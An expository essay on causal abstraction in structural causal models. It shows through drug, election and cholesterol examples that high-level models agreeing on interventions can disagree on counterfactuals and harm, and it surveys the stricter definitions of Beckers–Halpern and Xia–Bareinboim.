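# Whether causal abstraction preserves judgments about counterfactuals, actual causes and harm

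## Causal models, counterfactuals and maps between levels of description

A causal model consists of variables and rules by which some of them determine others. People often have more than one causal model of the same thing. A litre of gas can be described as about 10²² molecules in motion or by its temperature and pressure. An election can be described as a long list of individual voters or as a few groups with a vote total for each. A causal abstraction relates a detailed (low-level) model to a coarser (high-level) one so that the coarser model counts as a faithful description of the same situation. *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models* (Zennaro, 2022) reviewed the formal definitions and traced the first to *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017). The definitions differ considerably, but they all require the two models to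 predict the same results, at least approximately, when someone intervenes on the system by setting a variable directly.

Doctors and engineers need to predict the effects of interventions before they act. Afterwards, people ask whether a patient who died without a drug would have lived with it, whether the lack of it killed her, and whether anyone harmed her or is to blame. These questions concern one particular case and what would have happened in it. It is far from obvious that two models which agree about the effects of interventions must also agree on the answers.

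### Structural causal models

The usual formal tool is the structural causal model, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl did most to develop. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it by four components:

- background variables, whose values come from outside the model (the literature calls them exogenous);
- the variables that the model explains (endogenous);
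- one equation for each explained variable, which computes its value from background variables and other explained variables;
- a probability distribution over the background variables.

A context is one full setting of the background variables. If the equations contain no loops, the context fixes the value of every other variable, so all the randomness in the model comes from which context occurs. A context can represent a single patient or election, including everything about it that matters to the outcome.

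Bareinboim and colleagues work through a medical example with three explained variables, each either 0 or 1: Z (the patient has hypertension), X (the patient takes a drug) and Y (the patient survives). There are four background variables, independent of one another. R stands for natural resistance to the disease and equals 1 with probability 0.25. The other three, U_Z, U_X and U_Y, stand for everything else that affects the symptom, the prescription and survival, and they equal 1 with probabilities 0.95, 0.9 and 0.7. The equations come to this:

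- Z = 1 exactly when R = 1 and U_Z = 1.
- X = 1 exactly when U_X has the same value as Z.
- Y = 1 exactly when either X = 1 and R = 1, or X = 0 and U_Y has the same value as R.

Only resistant patients develop the symptom, and physicians mostly give the drug to patients with the symptom and withhold it from the rest. With the drug, every resistant patient survives and every other patient dies. Without it, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive.

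An intervention replaces the equations of the chosen variables with constants. For example, giving everyone the drug, written do(X = 1), replaces the equation for X with X = 1. The other equations and the distribution over contexts do not change.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorted causal questions into three layers, now called Pearl's hierarchy. The first concerns what we learn by observing, the second what would happen if we intervened, and the third what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. The medical model gives a very different answer at each layer.

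The observed survival rate among patients who took the drug is about 0.74. The contexts in which X = 1 have a total probability of 0.29. Those in which the patient is also resistant, and therefore survives, have probability 0.25 × (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1) = 0.215, and 0.215 / 0.29 is about 0.74. Among patients who did not take the drug, the rate is about 0.32. Anyone who read only the hospital's records would conclude that the drug works.

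Suppose a health official gives the drug to everybody. Survival then depends on resistance alone, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.25. If the official withholds it from everybody, the probability of survival is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.4. On average the drug lowers survival by 15 percentage points. It was associated with higher survival in the records because physicians had given it mostly to patients whom it helps.

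The third question is about patients who went without the drug and died. Would they have lived if they had taken it? In symbols this is P(Y_{X=1} = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0), where Y_{X=1} is the value that Y would have had under do(X = 1). The calculation takes three steps, which *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning* (2023), a survey, lists under their usual names:

1. Abduction: use what happened to work out which contexts are still possible, and how likely each is. Untreated patients who died were resistant with probability 0.0105 and not resistant with probability 0.4725, which makes 0.483 together.
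2. Action: replace the equation for X with X = 1.
3. Prediction: run the altered equations on the contexts from the first step. Only the resistant patients survive, so the answer is 0.0105 / 0.483, or about 0.022.

Roughly 2% of these patients would have lived. The same method shows that about 90% of the patients who survived without the drug would have died with it. The physicians' selective prescribing served their patients well, which neither the drug's average effect nor the raw survival rates show.

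The third layer differs from the second in that the same context enters the calculation twice, once with the original equations and once with the altered ones. For example, suppose one patient has R = 1, U_Z = 0, U_X = 1 and U_Y = 0, and another has R = 0, U_Z = 0, U_X = 1 and U_Y = 1. By the equations, neither has the symptom, neither takes the drug, and both die, so their charts are identical. With the drug, though, the first would have lived and the second would have died anyway. Repeating the treatment on other people cannot show which of the two a given dead patient was. Pearl's *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) makes the general point that nobody can re-run a controlled experiment on the people who received the drug to see how they would have fared without it.

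Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for almost all structural causal models, in a precise mathematical sense, information from a lower layer leaves some questions at a higher layer unanswered. This limits what data can reveal, but someone who has the whole model, including its equations and distribution, can compute answers at all three layers. So when two complete models describe the same situation at different levels of detail, each can be used to answer any counterfactual question that its own variables can express. The remaining question is whether the two models give matching answers.

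### The abstraction map

Comparing the models requires an abstraction map, written τ, which is a function that takes each low-level state (a value for every explained variable of the low-level model) to a high-level state. Usually many low-level states go to the same high-level state.

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, give the example of an election. Ninety-nine voters vote for or against a proposition, and the campaign in favour can run one, both or neither of two advertisements. The low-level model has a variable for each advertisement, A₁ and A₂, a variable X_i for each voter (1 for a yes, 0 for a no) and a variable T for the number of yes votes. A background variable for each voter determines how that voter would vote under each of the four combinations of advertisements, and two more background variables determine which advertisements run.

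The voters fall into three blocs of 33, which might be older wealthy voters, suburban mothers and young single people. Under any given combination of advertisements, all members of a bloc have the same probability of voting yes. The high-level model keeps A₁ and A₂, replaces the individual voters with one variable for each bloc's total of yes votes (G₁, G₂ and G₃), and replaces T with T′, which records only which side won. The map τ adds up the yes votes in each bloc and checks for an overall majority.

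Suppose the campaign runs the first advertisement and not the second. There are two ways to get to a high-level description of the result. One can set A₁ = 1 and A₂ = 0 in the low-level model, let all 99 people vote, and then apply τ. If the blocs cast 20, 15 and 18 yes votes, that makes 53, and the proposition passes. Or one can move to the high-level model at once, set A₁ = 1 and A₂ = 0 there, and read off the bloc totals and the winner. The basic demand on an abstraction is that both routes lead to the same place: intervening and then abstracting gives the same result as abstracting and then intervening. In a model with probabilities, "the same result" means the same distribution over high-level states. If i is a low-level intervention and ω(i) the high-level intervention that matches it, the demand reads

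τ(P_low under i) = P_high under ω(i), for every permitted i.

This is interventional consistency, which belongs to the second layer of Pearl's hierarchy because each side of the equation concerns one intervention at a time.

The equation applies only when a low-level intervention has a high-level match, and some have none. Beckers and Halpern give the example of making voter 3 vote yes. It is hard to name a matching high-level intervention, because the first bloc's total, G₁, rises by one if voter 3 would have voted no and otherwise stays the same. In their first version of the example, they avoid the difficulty by permitting interventions only on the advertisements. Later in the paper, they use τ to define the match. They apply τ to every low-level state compatible with an intervention. If the resulting high-level states are exactly those in which certain variables have certain values, the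 match is the intervention that sets those variables to those values. Fixing voter 3's vote at yes has no match, because G₁ can then be anything from 1 to 33, which is neither a single value nor the full range from 0 to 33. Fixing all 33 votes in the first bloc, with 20 of them yes, matches setting G₁ to 20.

There are more than 573 million ways to pick which 20 of the 33 vote yes. Each is a realisation of G₁ = 20, meaning a low-level setting that τ maps to that value. Which one occurs makes no difference to who wins, because the result depends only on the totals.

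Rubenstein and colleagues use blood cholesterol to show how an attempted abstraction fails. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease and assigned patients to diets that would raise or lower it. Some trials found that higher totals made heart disease more common, while others found that they made it less common. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL, and according to the medical consensus the paper cites, LDL is bad for the heart and HDL is good for it. A diet that adds LDL and a diet that adds HDL can produce the same total but have opposite effects on the heart. A high-level model whose only variables are total cholesterol and heart disease makes a single prediction for "set the total to 200", which must be wrong for at least one of the diets.

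### Four judgments about a particular case

If the proposition in the election example passed by 53 votes to 46 after the campaign ran the first advertisement, people may want to make at least four kinds of judgment about it. A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened in this election if something had been different, for instance that the proposition would still have passed, by 52 to 47, if one yes voter had voted no. A claim of actual causation is that a particular event caused this particular outcome. The advertisement may have caused the victory, for example, whatever advertisements tend to do in general. A judgment of responsibility or blame divides responsibility for the outcome among those who contributed to it, and a single yes voter would ordinarily get a smaller share for a result of 53 to 46 than for one of 50 to 49. A judgment of harm compares how someone fared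 with how they would have fared under a default. If the proposition closed a clinic and the default is running no advertisement, the campaign may have harmed the clinic's patients.

All four depend on the context. Halpern and Pearl's standard account defines actual causes relative to both a model and a context, as *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) notes. Most work on abstraction has dealt with interventions, one layer below counterfactuals. Rubenstein and colleagues say they did not discuss counterfactual reasoning, and nine years later *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) still sets counterfactual quantities aside. One exception is *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026), which requires the two models to coincide in every context.

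The gap matters wherever someone states values in terms of one model and then has to act on another. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc 2011) describes this problem for an agent that has a model of its environment, called an ontology, and a utility function that assigns a number to each state in that model. Suppose the agent's goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the motion of atoms. If it then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, the goal may no longer have a clear meaning. De Blanc proposes building a map φ from the states of the new model to those of the old one, and valuing each new state by the old state, or mixture of old states, that φ assigns to it. When the new model is the finer of the two, φ runs from fine to coarse, as τ does. In the test case, an agent wants to stand at the right end of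 a corridor with four positions and discovers that there are five. The best map from ten runs of a search program sent each end to the corresponding end and split the middle position about evenly between the two inner positions of the old corridor, so the agent still values only the right end. The program chose φ and a map in the other direction by how well they let each model reproduce the other's predictions about the results of actions and what the agent would see. That may well be enough for a goal of being in a particular place. But a goal such as "do not harm anyone" also depends on what would have happened in the same case if the agent had acted otherwise, and agreement about the results of each action separately does not directly constrain that.

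## Why agreement about interventions does not settle counterfactuals

Two causal models can predict the same result for every intervention and still imply opposite conclusions about what would have happened to a particular patient. The usual definitions of abstraction allow this because they compare the models one intervention at a time.

### Exact transformations

Rubenstein and colleagues attach a list of permitted interventions to each model, which need not include every intervention one could write down. In one of their examples, a room has two light bulbs and a window without curtains. The permitted interventions are removing either bulb alone, removing both, and doing nothing (the empty intervention).

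Write L for the low-level state and H for the high-level state. The high-level model is an exact transformation of the low-level model if the two are interventionally consistent for some function ω from the low-level list to the high-level list, that is, if

P(τ(L) = h | do(i)) = P(H = h | do(ω(i))), for every permitted i and every high-level state h.

The function ω must also map at least one low-level intervention to each high-level intervention on the list. Heating a gas, for example, must correspond to something one could do to its molecules. ω must also preserve order, meaning that if intervention j does everything intervention i does and possibly more, then ω(j) must do everything ω(i) does.

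The second condition rules out some odd pairings. Suppose that the low-level variable X₁ is random, X₂ equals −X₁, and the high-level model's only variable is their sum. The sum is 0 when nobody intervenes, but random when someone sets X₂ to 0. Without the order condition, doing nothing at the low level could match "set the sum to 0" at the high level, while setting X₂ to 0 could match doing nothing. The high-level model would then describe an untouched system as one that someone had intervened on.

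Both conditions concern which interventions correspond to which. The equation compares two probability distributions for each i, but it does not describe what would have happened in the same case under two different interventions.

### The same requirement in methods that learn abstractions

A second line of work starts from Rischel's 2020 category-theoretic definition of abstraction. *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (Zennaro, Drávucz and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with two laboratories that study lung cancer. One models smoking, tar deposits and cancer, and the other models only smoking and cancer. An abstraction in Rischel's sense selects the relevant low-level variables (here smoking and cancer, so tar is a dropped variable), assigns each of them to a high-level variable, and gives each high-level variable a function α that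 translates low-level values into high-level ones.

Let μ be the low-level table of probabilities for cancer under each intervention on smoking, and let ν be the corresponding high-level table. The abstraction is consistent for this pair of variables if

α_cancer ∘ μ = ν ∘ α_smoking.

The condition requires that intervening and then abstracting (the left side) give the same result as abstracting and then intervening (the right side). When every variable has finitely many values, all four symbols stand for matrices and the condition equates two matrix products. Each column of μ gives the distribution of outcomes for one setting of the cause, but no entry links a person's outcome under one setting to the same person's outcome under another.

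Exact equality is rare in practice, so Rischel also defined an error. It is the largest Jensen–Shannon distance (a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are) between the two sides over all the interventions considered. Zennaro and colleagues take both models as known and search for the translation functions with the smallest error. They used this method to combine data from expensive experiments on battery coatings in French and British laboratories.

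D'Acunto, Zennaro and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle*, assume much less. They work without either causal model or any data from interventions, so they look for a map under which the abstracted low-level observations follow the high-level distribution. They acknowledge that this guarantees interventional consistency only if the search finds the true abstraction, and a good fit does not prove that it has. In their main application, whenever a matrix V fits perfectly, so does −V. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) builds causal models from probabilities, without structural equations, but it too requires that interventions and transformations commute.

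### A drug that saves half the patients and kills the other half

Suppose a drug saves patients with one genotype and kills patients with the other. The low-level model has three variables:

- Genotype G is 0 or 1, each with probability 1/2.
- Dose T is 0, 5 or 10 mg, each with probability 1/3, independently of G.
- Survival is Y = (T > 0) XOR G. XOR means "exactly one of the two", so Y = 1 if the patient took some of the drug or has G = 1, but not both.

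Patients with G = 0 live if they take the drug and die if they do not. For patients with G = 1, the outcomes are reversed.

The high-level model has two variables, X and Y. X is 1 if the patient took any of the drug, which happens with probability 2/3. Y is survival and equals U, a fair coin flip independent of X. The abstraction map τ drops the genotype, maps the dose to X and leaves Y unchanged. The two doses that map to X = 1 are 5 and 10 mg.

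Permit interventions on the dose, on survival, on both, or on neither. The two models then agree every time:

- If nobody intervenes, two thirds of patients take the drug in both models, and half survive whether they take it or not.
- Under do(T = 0), the patients with G = 1 survive, which is half of them. Under the matching do(X = 0), half survive because U is a fair coin.
- Under do(T = 5) or do(T = 10), the patients with G = 0 survive, again half. Both interventions match do(X = 1), under which half survive.
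- Setting Y directly leaves the distribution of doses as it was in both models, and setting both variables leaves nothing to compare.

The high-level model is therefore an exact transformation of the low-level one, and it also meets Rischel's condition. We can now compare how each patient would have fared with and without the drug.

| Without the drug | With the drug | Low-level probability | High-level probability |
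|---|---|---|---|
| lives | lives | 0 | 1/2 |
| lives | dies | 1/2 | 0 |
| dies | lives | 1/2 | 0 |
| dies | dies | 0 | 1/2 |

In the low-level model the drug determines whether each patient lives or dies, while in the high-level model it makes no difference to any patient's survival. Take a patient who took 5 mg and died. In the low-level model she must have had G = 1, so she would certainly have lived without the drug. In the high-level model U must have been 0, so she would certainly have died anyway. If we judge harm by comparing her death with what would have happened without the drug, then the drug harmed her according to the low-level model but not according to the high-level one.

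Merging the two doses did not cause this, since 5 and 10 mg have the same effect on each patient. Dropping the genotype need not cause it either. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that dropping a variable on which nobody intervenes gives an exact transformation if the variable becomes part of the background. If we do that with G and then merge the doses, the high-level equation becomes Y = X XOR U, where U is now the patient's genotype. This model has the same two variables as before and the same probabilities under every permitted intervention, and its counterfactuals are correct. Y = U and Y = X XOR U both satisfy the definition of an exact transformation, although they imply different effects of the drug for every patient.

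The equation Y = U works only if the genotypes are equally common. If 60% of patients have G = 1, then 60% survive without the drug and 40% with it, and one coin cannot give both rates. Two independent coins can, one for survival without the drug (probability 0.6) and one for survival with it (probability 0.4). That model again matches every permitted intervention, but it implies that 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of patients would live untreated and die treated, when the true figure is 60%.

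The original example also poses a problem for a method that searches for the map with the smallest interventional error. There are six ways to sort three doses into two non-empty groups labelled X = 0 and X = 1, and two ways to pair life and death in one model with life and death in the other, which makes 12 candidate maps. Because half the patients survive at every dose, all 12 have zero error for the effect of X on Y. One of them counts 5 mg as no drug, and another pairs life in each model with death in the other.

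### Two unrelated models that abstract each other

The definition of an exact transformation can fail more badly than this. Beckers and Halpern take any two models, give one context in each probability 1, and permit only the empty intervention. They then let τ map every state of the first model to the one state that actually occurs in the second.

For instance, the first model could describe an election in which a proposition passes by 53 votes to 46, and the second a patient who takes no drug and dies. The map τ sends every possible state of the election to "no drug, dead", which is also the state the medical model always produces when nobody intervenes. The equation therefore holds, and the medical model is an exact transformation of the election. A second map, which sends every state of the patient to the actual election result, makes the election an exact transformation of the medical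 model.

Beckers and Halpern conclude that exact transformations do not capture what abstraction is, because the high-level model can be arbitrary in any context that never leads to a state with positive probability. A short list of interventions or a narrow distribution over contexts therefore leaves the high-level model almost unconstrained. They propose a stricter relation, the uniform transformation, which requires that for every distribution over low-level contexts, some distribution over high-level contexts makes the transformation exact. They prove that this condition holds if and only if a suitable context map exists.

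The equation Y = U in the drug example fails the stricter test. If every patient has G = 0, everyone lives with the drug and dies without it. No distribution for a coin unaffected by the drug can reproduce that.

Beckers and Halpern write that their two unrelated models also fail this requirement, but the models satisfy it under their own definition. Every election maps to "no drug, dead", so the equation holds for any distribution over elections, as long as the context chosen for the patient has probability 1. They later add a requirement that does exclude the pair. Every high-level state must correspond to at least one low-level state, and no election maps to a patient who lives.

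### What "almost never" means

Xia and Bareinboim (2024), in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, define agreement separately for each layer of Pearl's hierarchy. On the third layer they compare joint probabilities. For two low-level interventions i and j, the requirement comes to

P(τ(L) = a under i, and τ(L) = b under j) = P(H = a under ω(i), and H = b under ω(j)),

where each side applies both interventions to the same context, and similarly for three or more interventions. This is counterfactual consistency. If all the interventions are the same, the requirement reduces to interventional consistency. The table above shows the drug example failing it.

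The Abstract Causal Hierarchy Theorem states that a high-level model which agrees with the low-level model on one layer will "almost never" agree with it on a higher one. The paper that introduces the theorem illustrates the step from the first layer (observations) to the second (interventions) with a cancer drug given in two doses. Wealthier patients are more likely to take both doses, and the two doses together help only wealthier patients. Among patients who took both, 85.3% recover, but if everyone had to take both, only 50% would. A high-level model that merges the doses into one treatment variable can match all the observed frequencies and still predict that 85.3% would recover if everyone had to take both, as one model in the paper does.

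In the example of the drug and the two genotypes, a high-level model divides patients into the four kinds in the table, and we can keep X independent of a patient's kind. Let q be the proportion who would live untreated and die treated. Half of all patients survive untreated, so 1/2 − q would live either way. Half survive treated, so the drug would save a proportion q. The remaining 1/2 − q would die either way. Agreement about interventions fixes everything except q, which can be any number from 0 to 1/2.

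The equation Y = U corresponds to q = 0, two independent fair coins to q = 1/4, and Y = X XOR U to q = 1/2. All the models in this range are interventionally consistent with the low-level model, but only q = 1/2 is counterfactually consistent with it, and a single point on a line segment has length zero. "Almost never" means that, among the models that agree on the lower layer, those that also agree on the higher one have measure zero (zero length, area or volume, depending on how many parameters are free).

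The interventions settle the matter only when one of the two survival rates is exactly 0 or 1. For example, if every treated patient survives, no patient would die if treated, so q must be 0. If we plot the possible pairs of rates as points in a square, these exceptions are its edges, which have no area.

The general result relies on a theorem that Bareinboim and colleagues proved for models with the same variables. Xia and Bareinboim assume that the grouping of low-level states allows at least one high-level model, M*, to match the low-level model on all three layers. Any other high-level model then agrees with the low-level model on a given layer exactly when it agrees with M* on that layer. This reduces the comparison between levels to a comparison between two high-level models, and for almost all models, agreement on a lower layer does not guarantee agreement on higher layers.

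### Why counterfactual agreement is still attainable

Counterfactual agreement is still possible under the theorem, and the argument just given starts from a model, M*, that has it. Almost no real number is a whole number, in the same technical sense, but whole numbers are easy to name. Someone who chooses a high-level model only because it fits the results of interventions has no reason to expect q to be correct, but someone who knows the low-level equations can calculate q.

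Xia and Bareinboim give a procedure for this:

1. Keep the low-level background variables and their distribution.
2. Make one high-level variable for each cluster, with the values that τ assigns to it.
3. To compute a high-level variable from its high-level inputs, choose any realisation of those inputs, run the low-level equations on it, and apply τ to the result.

In the drug example, the third step represents X = 1 by 5 mg (10 mg would give the same result), and the patient then lives exactly when G = 0. With X = 0, the patient lives exactly when G = 1. The procedure therefore returns Y = X XOR U, where U is the genotype. For the cancer drug, it gives the correct 50% for compulsory treatment and the correct 5% for patients who would recover without the full treatment but not with it.

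The third step works only if the choice of realisation makes no difference. Xia and Bareinboim call this the abstract invariance condition. It requires that, in every context, two low-level states with the same high-level description have effects that also share a high-level description. They prove that a high-level model with full counterfactual agreement exists if and only if the low-level model, or another model that matches it on all three layers, meets the condition.

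Total cholesterol fails this condition because LDL and HDL have opposite effects on the heart. LDL minus HDL meets the condition in Xia and Bareinboim's simplified model, where each is either high or low. The only two states it merges (both high and both low) have the same effect on everyone.

The cholesterol total fails on interventions, but another grouping can get interventions right and fail only on counterfactuals. Suppose that, in the drug example, untreated patients always die, 5 mg saves only patients with G = 1, and 10 mg saves only patients with G = 0. Each dose saves half the patients, so a high-level model in which X = 1 means "took some of the drug" and half of those treated survive is still an exact transformation. In the low-level model, half of all patients would live on 5 mg and die on 10 mg. Both doses correspond to X = 1, and a patient cannot both live and die under do(X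 = 1), so every high-level model with these variables gives that event probability 0. The two models can agree on this counterfactual only if the high-level model distinguishes the two doses.

Even with a good grouping, the procedure needs the complete low-level model, which researchers seldom have. Xia and Bareinboim conclude that anyone working from data on the lower layers must add causal assumptions. They use a diagram showing which clusters directly affect which others and which share unobserved causes. In the original drug example, a diagram with a single arrow from X to Y would still allow any q between 0 and 1/2.

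## Definitions that require agreement case by case

A high-level model gives correct counterfactuals if every low-level case has a high-level counterpart that responds the same way to every matched intervention. Beckers and Halpern approach this requirement through four increasingly strict definitions: uniform transformation, τ-abstraction, strong τ-abstraction and constructive abstraction. Other researchers reach much the same requirement by comparing joint probabilities. Either way, the result depends heavily on which low-level interventions the definition permits.

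### Matching contexts with contexts

In a uniform transformation, every distribution over low-level contexts has a partner, which is a distribution over high-level contexts that makes the transformation exact. The same partner must work for all the permitted interventions. Beckers and Halpern's Theorem 3.8 states that this condition holds exactly when there is a context map κ such that

τ(L(u) under i) = H(κ(u)) under ω(i), for every low-level context u and every permitted intervention i.

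L(u) is the low-level state that context u produces, and H(κ(u)) is the high-level state that its counterpart κ(u) produces. The condition contains no probabilities. If u describes one patient, κ(u) describes the same patient, and the two models must agree about what happens to her under each intervention.

For one half of the proof, we assume that κ exists and take any distribution over low-level contexts. We give each high-level context the total probability of the low-level contexts that κ maps to it. Any high-level state h then has the same probability under ω(i) as the low-level states that τ maps to h have under i, so the transformation is exact.

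For the other half, suppose the transformation is uniform, and put all the probability on a single low-level context u. Each permitted intervention then has one certain result at the low level, so the partner distribution must give probability 1 to the set of high-level contexts that produce this result under the matching intervention. If there are finitely or countably many interventions, the intersection of these sets also has probability 1, so at least one high-level context belongs to all of them. That context behaves like u under every permitted intervention, and κ can send u to it.

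The theorem does not require the list of interventions to be countable, but its proof does, and the claim is false without that restriction. Suppose X can be any number from 0 to 1, and Y is always 0 in the low-level model. In the high-level model, the context is a number U from 0 to 1, and Y is 1 if X equals U and 0 otherwise. The permitted interventions set X to any number from 0 to 1. If U is uniformly random, it has probability 0 of equalling any particular number, so Y = 0 with probability 1 under each intervention, just as at the low level. But every high-level context gives Y = 1 for one value of X, so none of them matches a low-level context. This cannot happen in models with finitely many variables that each have finitely many values, because the list of interventions is then finite.

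### From matched contexts to counterfactuals

Agreement about counterfactuals follows from the context map κ. In the low-level model, the probability that the high-level description would be a under one permitted intervention i and b under another, j, is the probability of the contexts u for which τ(L(u) under i) = a and τ(L(u) under j) = b. By the condition on κ, these are exactly the contexts that κ sends to high-level contexts in which H = a under ω(i) and H = b under ω(j). If the high-level distribution is the one κ induces from the low-level distribution, the high-level model gives the same probability.

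The argument works for any number of interventions. It also covers conditional probabilities, such as the chance that an untreated patient who died would have lived with treatment, because these are ratios of joint probabilities. The two models are therefore counterfactually consistent.

In the drug example, the equation Y = U fails this test, because no single value of U makes a patient live without the drug and die with it. The equation Y = X XOR U passes if κ copies the genotype to U.

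The proviso about the high-level distribution matters for the high-level model that sorts patients into four kinds by whether they would survive with and without the drug. A context map exists, because G = 0 corresponds to living only with the drug and G = 1 to living only without it. The distribution that comes from κ gives each of these two kinds probability 1/2. Giving all four kinds probability 1/4 also makes the transformation exact, since half the patients still survive under each intervention on the dose, but it implies that the drug makes no difference to half of them.

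Uniform transformation relates sets of equations, so someone can still choose the wrong distribution afterwards. Xia and Bareinboim rule this out by assuming that the high-level distribution comes from the context map. They note that the definition of τ-abstraction does not state this assumption explicitly, although it fits the definition's purpose.

### Reading interventions off the abstraction map

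Some strange pairs of models still count as uniform transformations. Beckers and Halpern describe two models with the same two binary variables, which could stand for a switch and a lamp. In one model the lamp copies the switch, and in the other the two are unconnected. The only permitted interventions set the switch in the connected model, and set both the switch and the lamp to the same value in the unconnected one. If ω matches "switch on" with "switch on and lamp on", and likewise for "off", each model is a uniform transformation of the other. The problem is that ω matches different interventions even though the map τ leaves every state unchanged, so one would expect each intervention to match itself.

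In another of their examples, the high-level model has an extra variable X* that affects all the others. The map τ always gives X* the value 1, and the equations for that value are the same as in the low-level model. The equations for X* = 0 can be anything, so the high-level model implies counterfactuals about X* = 0 that correspond to nothing at the low level.

The definition of τ-abstraction excludes both pairs. It requires that:

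- τ reaches every high-level state;
- some context map satisfies the equation for κ and reaches every high-level context;
- the permitted high-level interventions are exactly the matches of the permitted low-level ones, where τ alone determines what matches what.

The rule for matching interventions is the same as in the election example. A low-level intervention that leaves every high-level state possible therefore matches the empty intervention.

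A low-level intervention can match the empty high-level intervention and still change the values of the high-level variables. One of Beckers and Halpern's examples has three binary low-level variables, which could stand for a heater in each of two rooms and a boiler that warms both rooms. The high-level model has one variable for each room, which is 1 if the room's heater or the boiler is warming it. Switching the boiler off leaves all four combinations of warm and cold rooms possible, so it matches the empty intervention. But if the boiler is on and both heaters are off, switching off the boiler changes both rooms from warm to cold. No single high-level context can give both of these outcomes under the empty intervention.

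Permitting only low-level interventions that include switching off the boiler restores the τ-abstraction, but it rules out the empty intervention, which leaves the house alone. The high-level model without any intervention then describes the house as it would be with the boiler off. If the boiler is actually on and the heaters are off, the model gives two cold rooms when both are warm. A τ-abstraction can therefore misdescribe what actually happened. Judging harm and blame requires comparing what happened with what would have happened, so the permitted interventions must include the empty one.

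### Strong and constructive abstraction

Strong τ-abstraction fixes which interventions are permitted. Every low-level intervention with a high-level match is permitted, including the empty intervention, and every high-level intervention must match some low-level one. Beckers and Halpern show that some sensible abstractions are not strong τ-abstractions.

For example, the low-level variables could be an object's velocity v, height h and mass m, and the high-level variables its kinetic energy mv²/2 and potential energy 9.81mh. Setting the mass matches the empty intervention, because velocity and height can still vary and so every combination of energies remains possible. But an object with v = h = 1 has energies of 0.5 and 9.81 if its mass is 1, and double those energies if its mass is 2. The energy model is still a τ-abstraction if the list contains only the empty intervention and interventions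 that set velocity, height and mass together.

Another example is a grid of 100 × 100 black or white pixels. One high-level variable is the number of black pixels in the upper half, and another is the number in the left half. The halves share a quarter of the grid, so the counts can differ by at most 2,500. No low-level intervention fixes one count and leaves the other free to take any value, so one can only set both counts together. A single variable for the number of black pixels in the two halves combined would give a strong abstraction.

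A constructive abstraction is a strong abstraction in which each high-level variable has a separate cluster of low-level variables, and the map τ computes it from that cluster alone. Any low-level variables left over are dropped variables. Beckers and Halpern expect constructive abstraction to be the most common kind in practice. They conjecture that, under a few minor technical conditions, every strong abstraction is constructive. Englberger and Dhami (2025), in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, say that their framework can describe strong abstractions that are not constructive.

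### Interventions on dropped variables

Beckers and Halpern write that a constructive abstraction marginalises the leftover variables, but they give no separate rule for interventions on those variables. Their general rule for matches still applies, with an odd consequence.

Of the two models of lung cancer, only the low-level one includes tar. Because τ ignores tar, fixing the amount of tar leaves every high-level state possible, so it matches the empty intervention. Strong abstraction permits every low-level intervention that has a match, including this one. The equation for κ then requires that setting the amount of tar never changes whether anyone smokes or gets cancer. Read literally, the definition allows a modeller to drop a variable only if it has no effect on the variables that remain.

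Beckers and Halpern probably did not intend this. They state that all three of Rubenstein and colleagues' applications are constructive abstractions, and one of these drops variables that nobody intervenes on, though they may well affect the variables that remain. Because setting a patient's genotype changes whether she survives, the literal reading would also exclude Y = X XOR U as an abstraction of the drug model, even though its counterfactuals are correct.

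The same problem can arise inside a cluster. Suppose a high-level model of the election records only whether each bloc had a majority in favour. Making voter 3 vote yes leaves both results possible in the first bloc, so it matches the empty intervention. But if the other 32 members split evenly and voter 3 would have voted no, making voter 3 vote yes creates a majority. The definition, read literally, excludes this model even if the outcome depends only on how many blocs have a majority.

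Xia and Bareinboim avoid both problems by changing the list. They permit a low-level intervention if and only if it sets all the variables in one or more clusters and no others. This excludes interventions on tar, the genotype or a single voter. They prove that every permitted intervention has a high-level match, found by applying τ to the chosen values, and that every high-level intervention matches at least one permitted intervention.

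In a footnote they acknowledge that some other interventions also have matches, but they call these contrived and consider it harmless to leave them out, since the list already covers all high-level interventions. The tar and bloc majority examples are ordinary, though, and the omission makes a difference. Xia and Bareinboim's own model of the cancer drug drops the patient's wealth, which affects whether she takes both doses. Without the restriction, their high-level model would not be a constructive abstraction.

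The restriction also limits what the definition guarantees. The guarantee covers whether a smoker would have developed cancer if she had not smoked, with the tar in her lungs responding as it normally would. It does not cover what would have happened if she had smoked but had no tar in her lungs, or if voter 3 had voted differently, even when such a change would affect a high-level variable.

A list of permitted interventions can also be too short. If it contains only the empty intervention, Y = U is a τ-abstraction of the drug model, because κ only has to record whether each patient took the drug and whether she survived. Adding do(T = 0) excludes this model. A patient with G = 1 who took the drug died but would have lived without it, so her U would have to be both 0 and 1.

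### Comparing joint probabilities directly

Xia and Bareinboim's own definition, layer-3 τ-consistency, is counterfactual consistency for interventions on whole clusters. They build it up from individual questions and do not mention a context map.

A study of restaurant meals illustrates the method. It combines grams of carbohydrate (C), fat (F) and protein (P) into calories with the formula 4C + 9F + 4P. Five grams of carbohydrate alone make 20 calories, and so do five grams of protein alone. The probability that C = 5 has no high-level counterpart because C is only part of a cluster. The probability that C = 5, F = 0 and P = 0 has none either, because this is only one realisation of 20 calories. The probability that the meal has 20 calories does have a low-level counterpart, which is the sum of the probabilities of all its realisations.

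Two models are consistent for a question if the high-level probability equals this sum. They are layer-3 τ-consistent if they are consistent for every question about whole clusters, including questions about what would happen in the same context under several interventions.

Defining agreement question by question allows for partial abstractions. For example, the model that assigns probability 1/4 to each of the four kinds of patient gives the correct survival rates but the wrong share of patients whom the drug would save. Someone who needs only the survival rates can use it safely.

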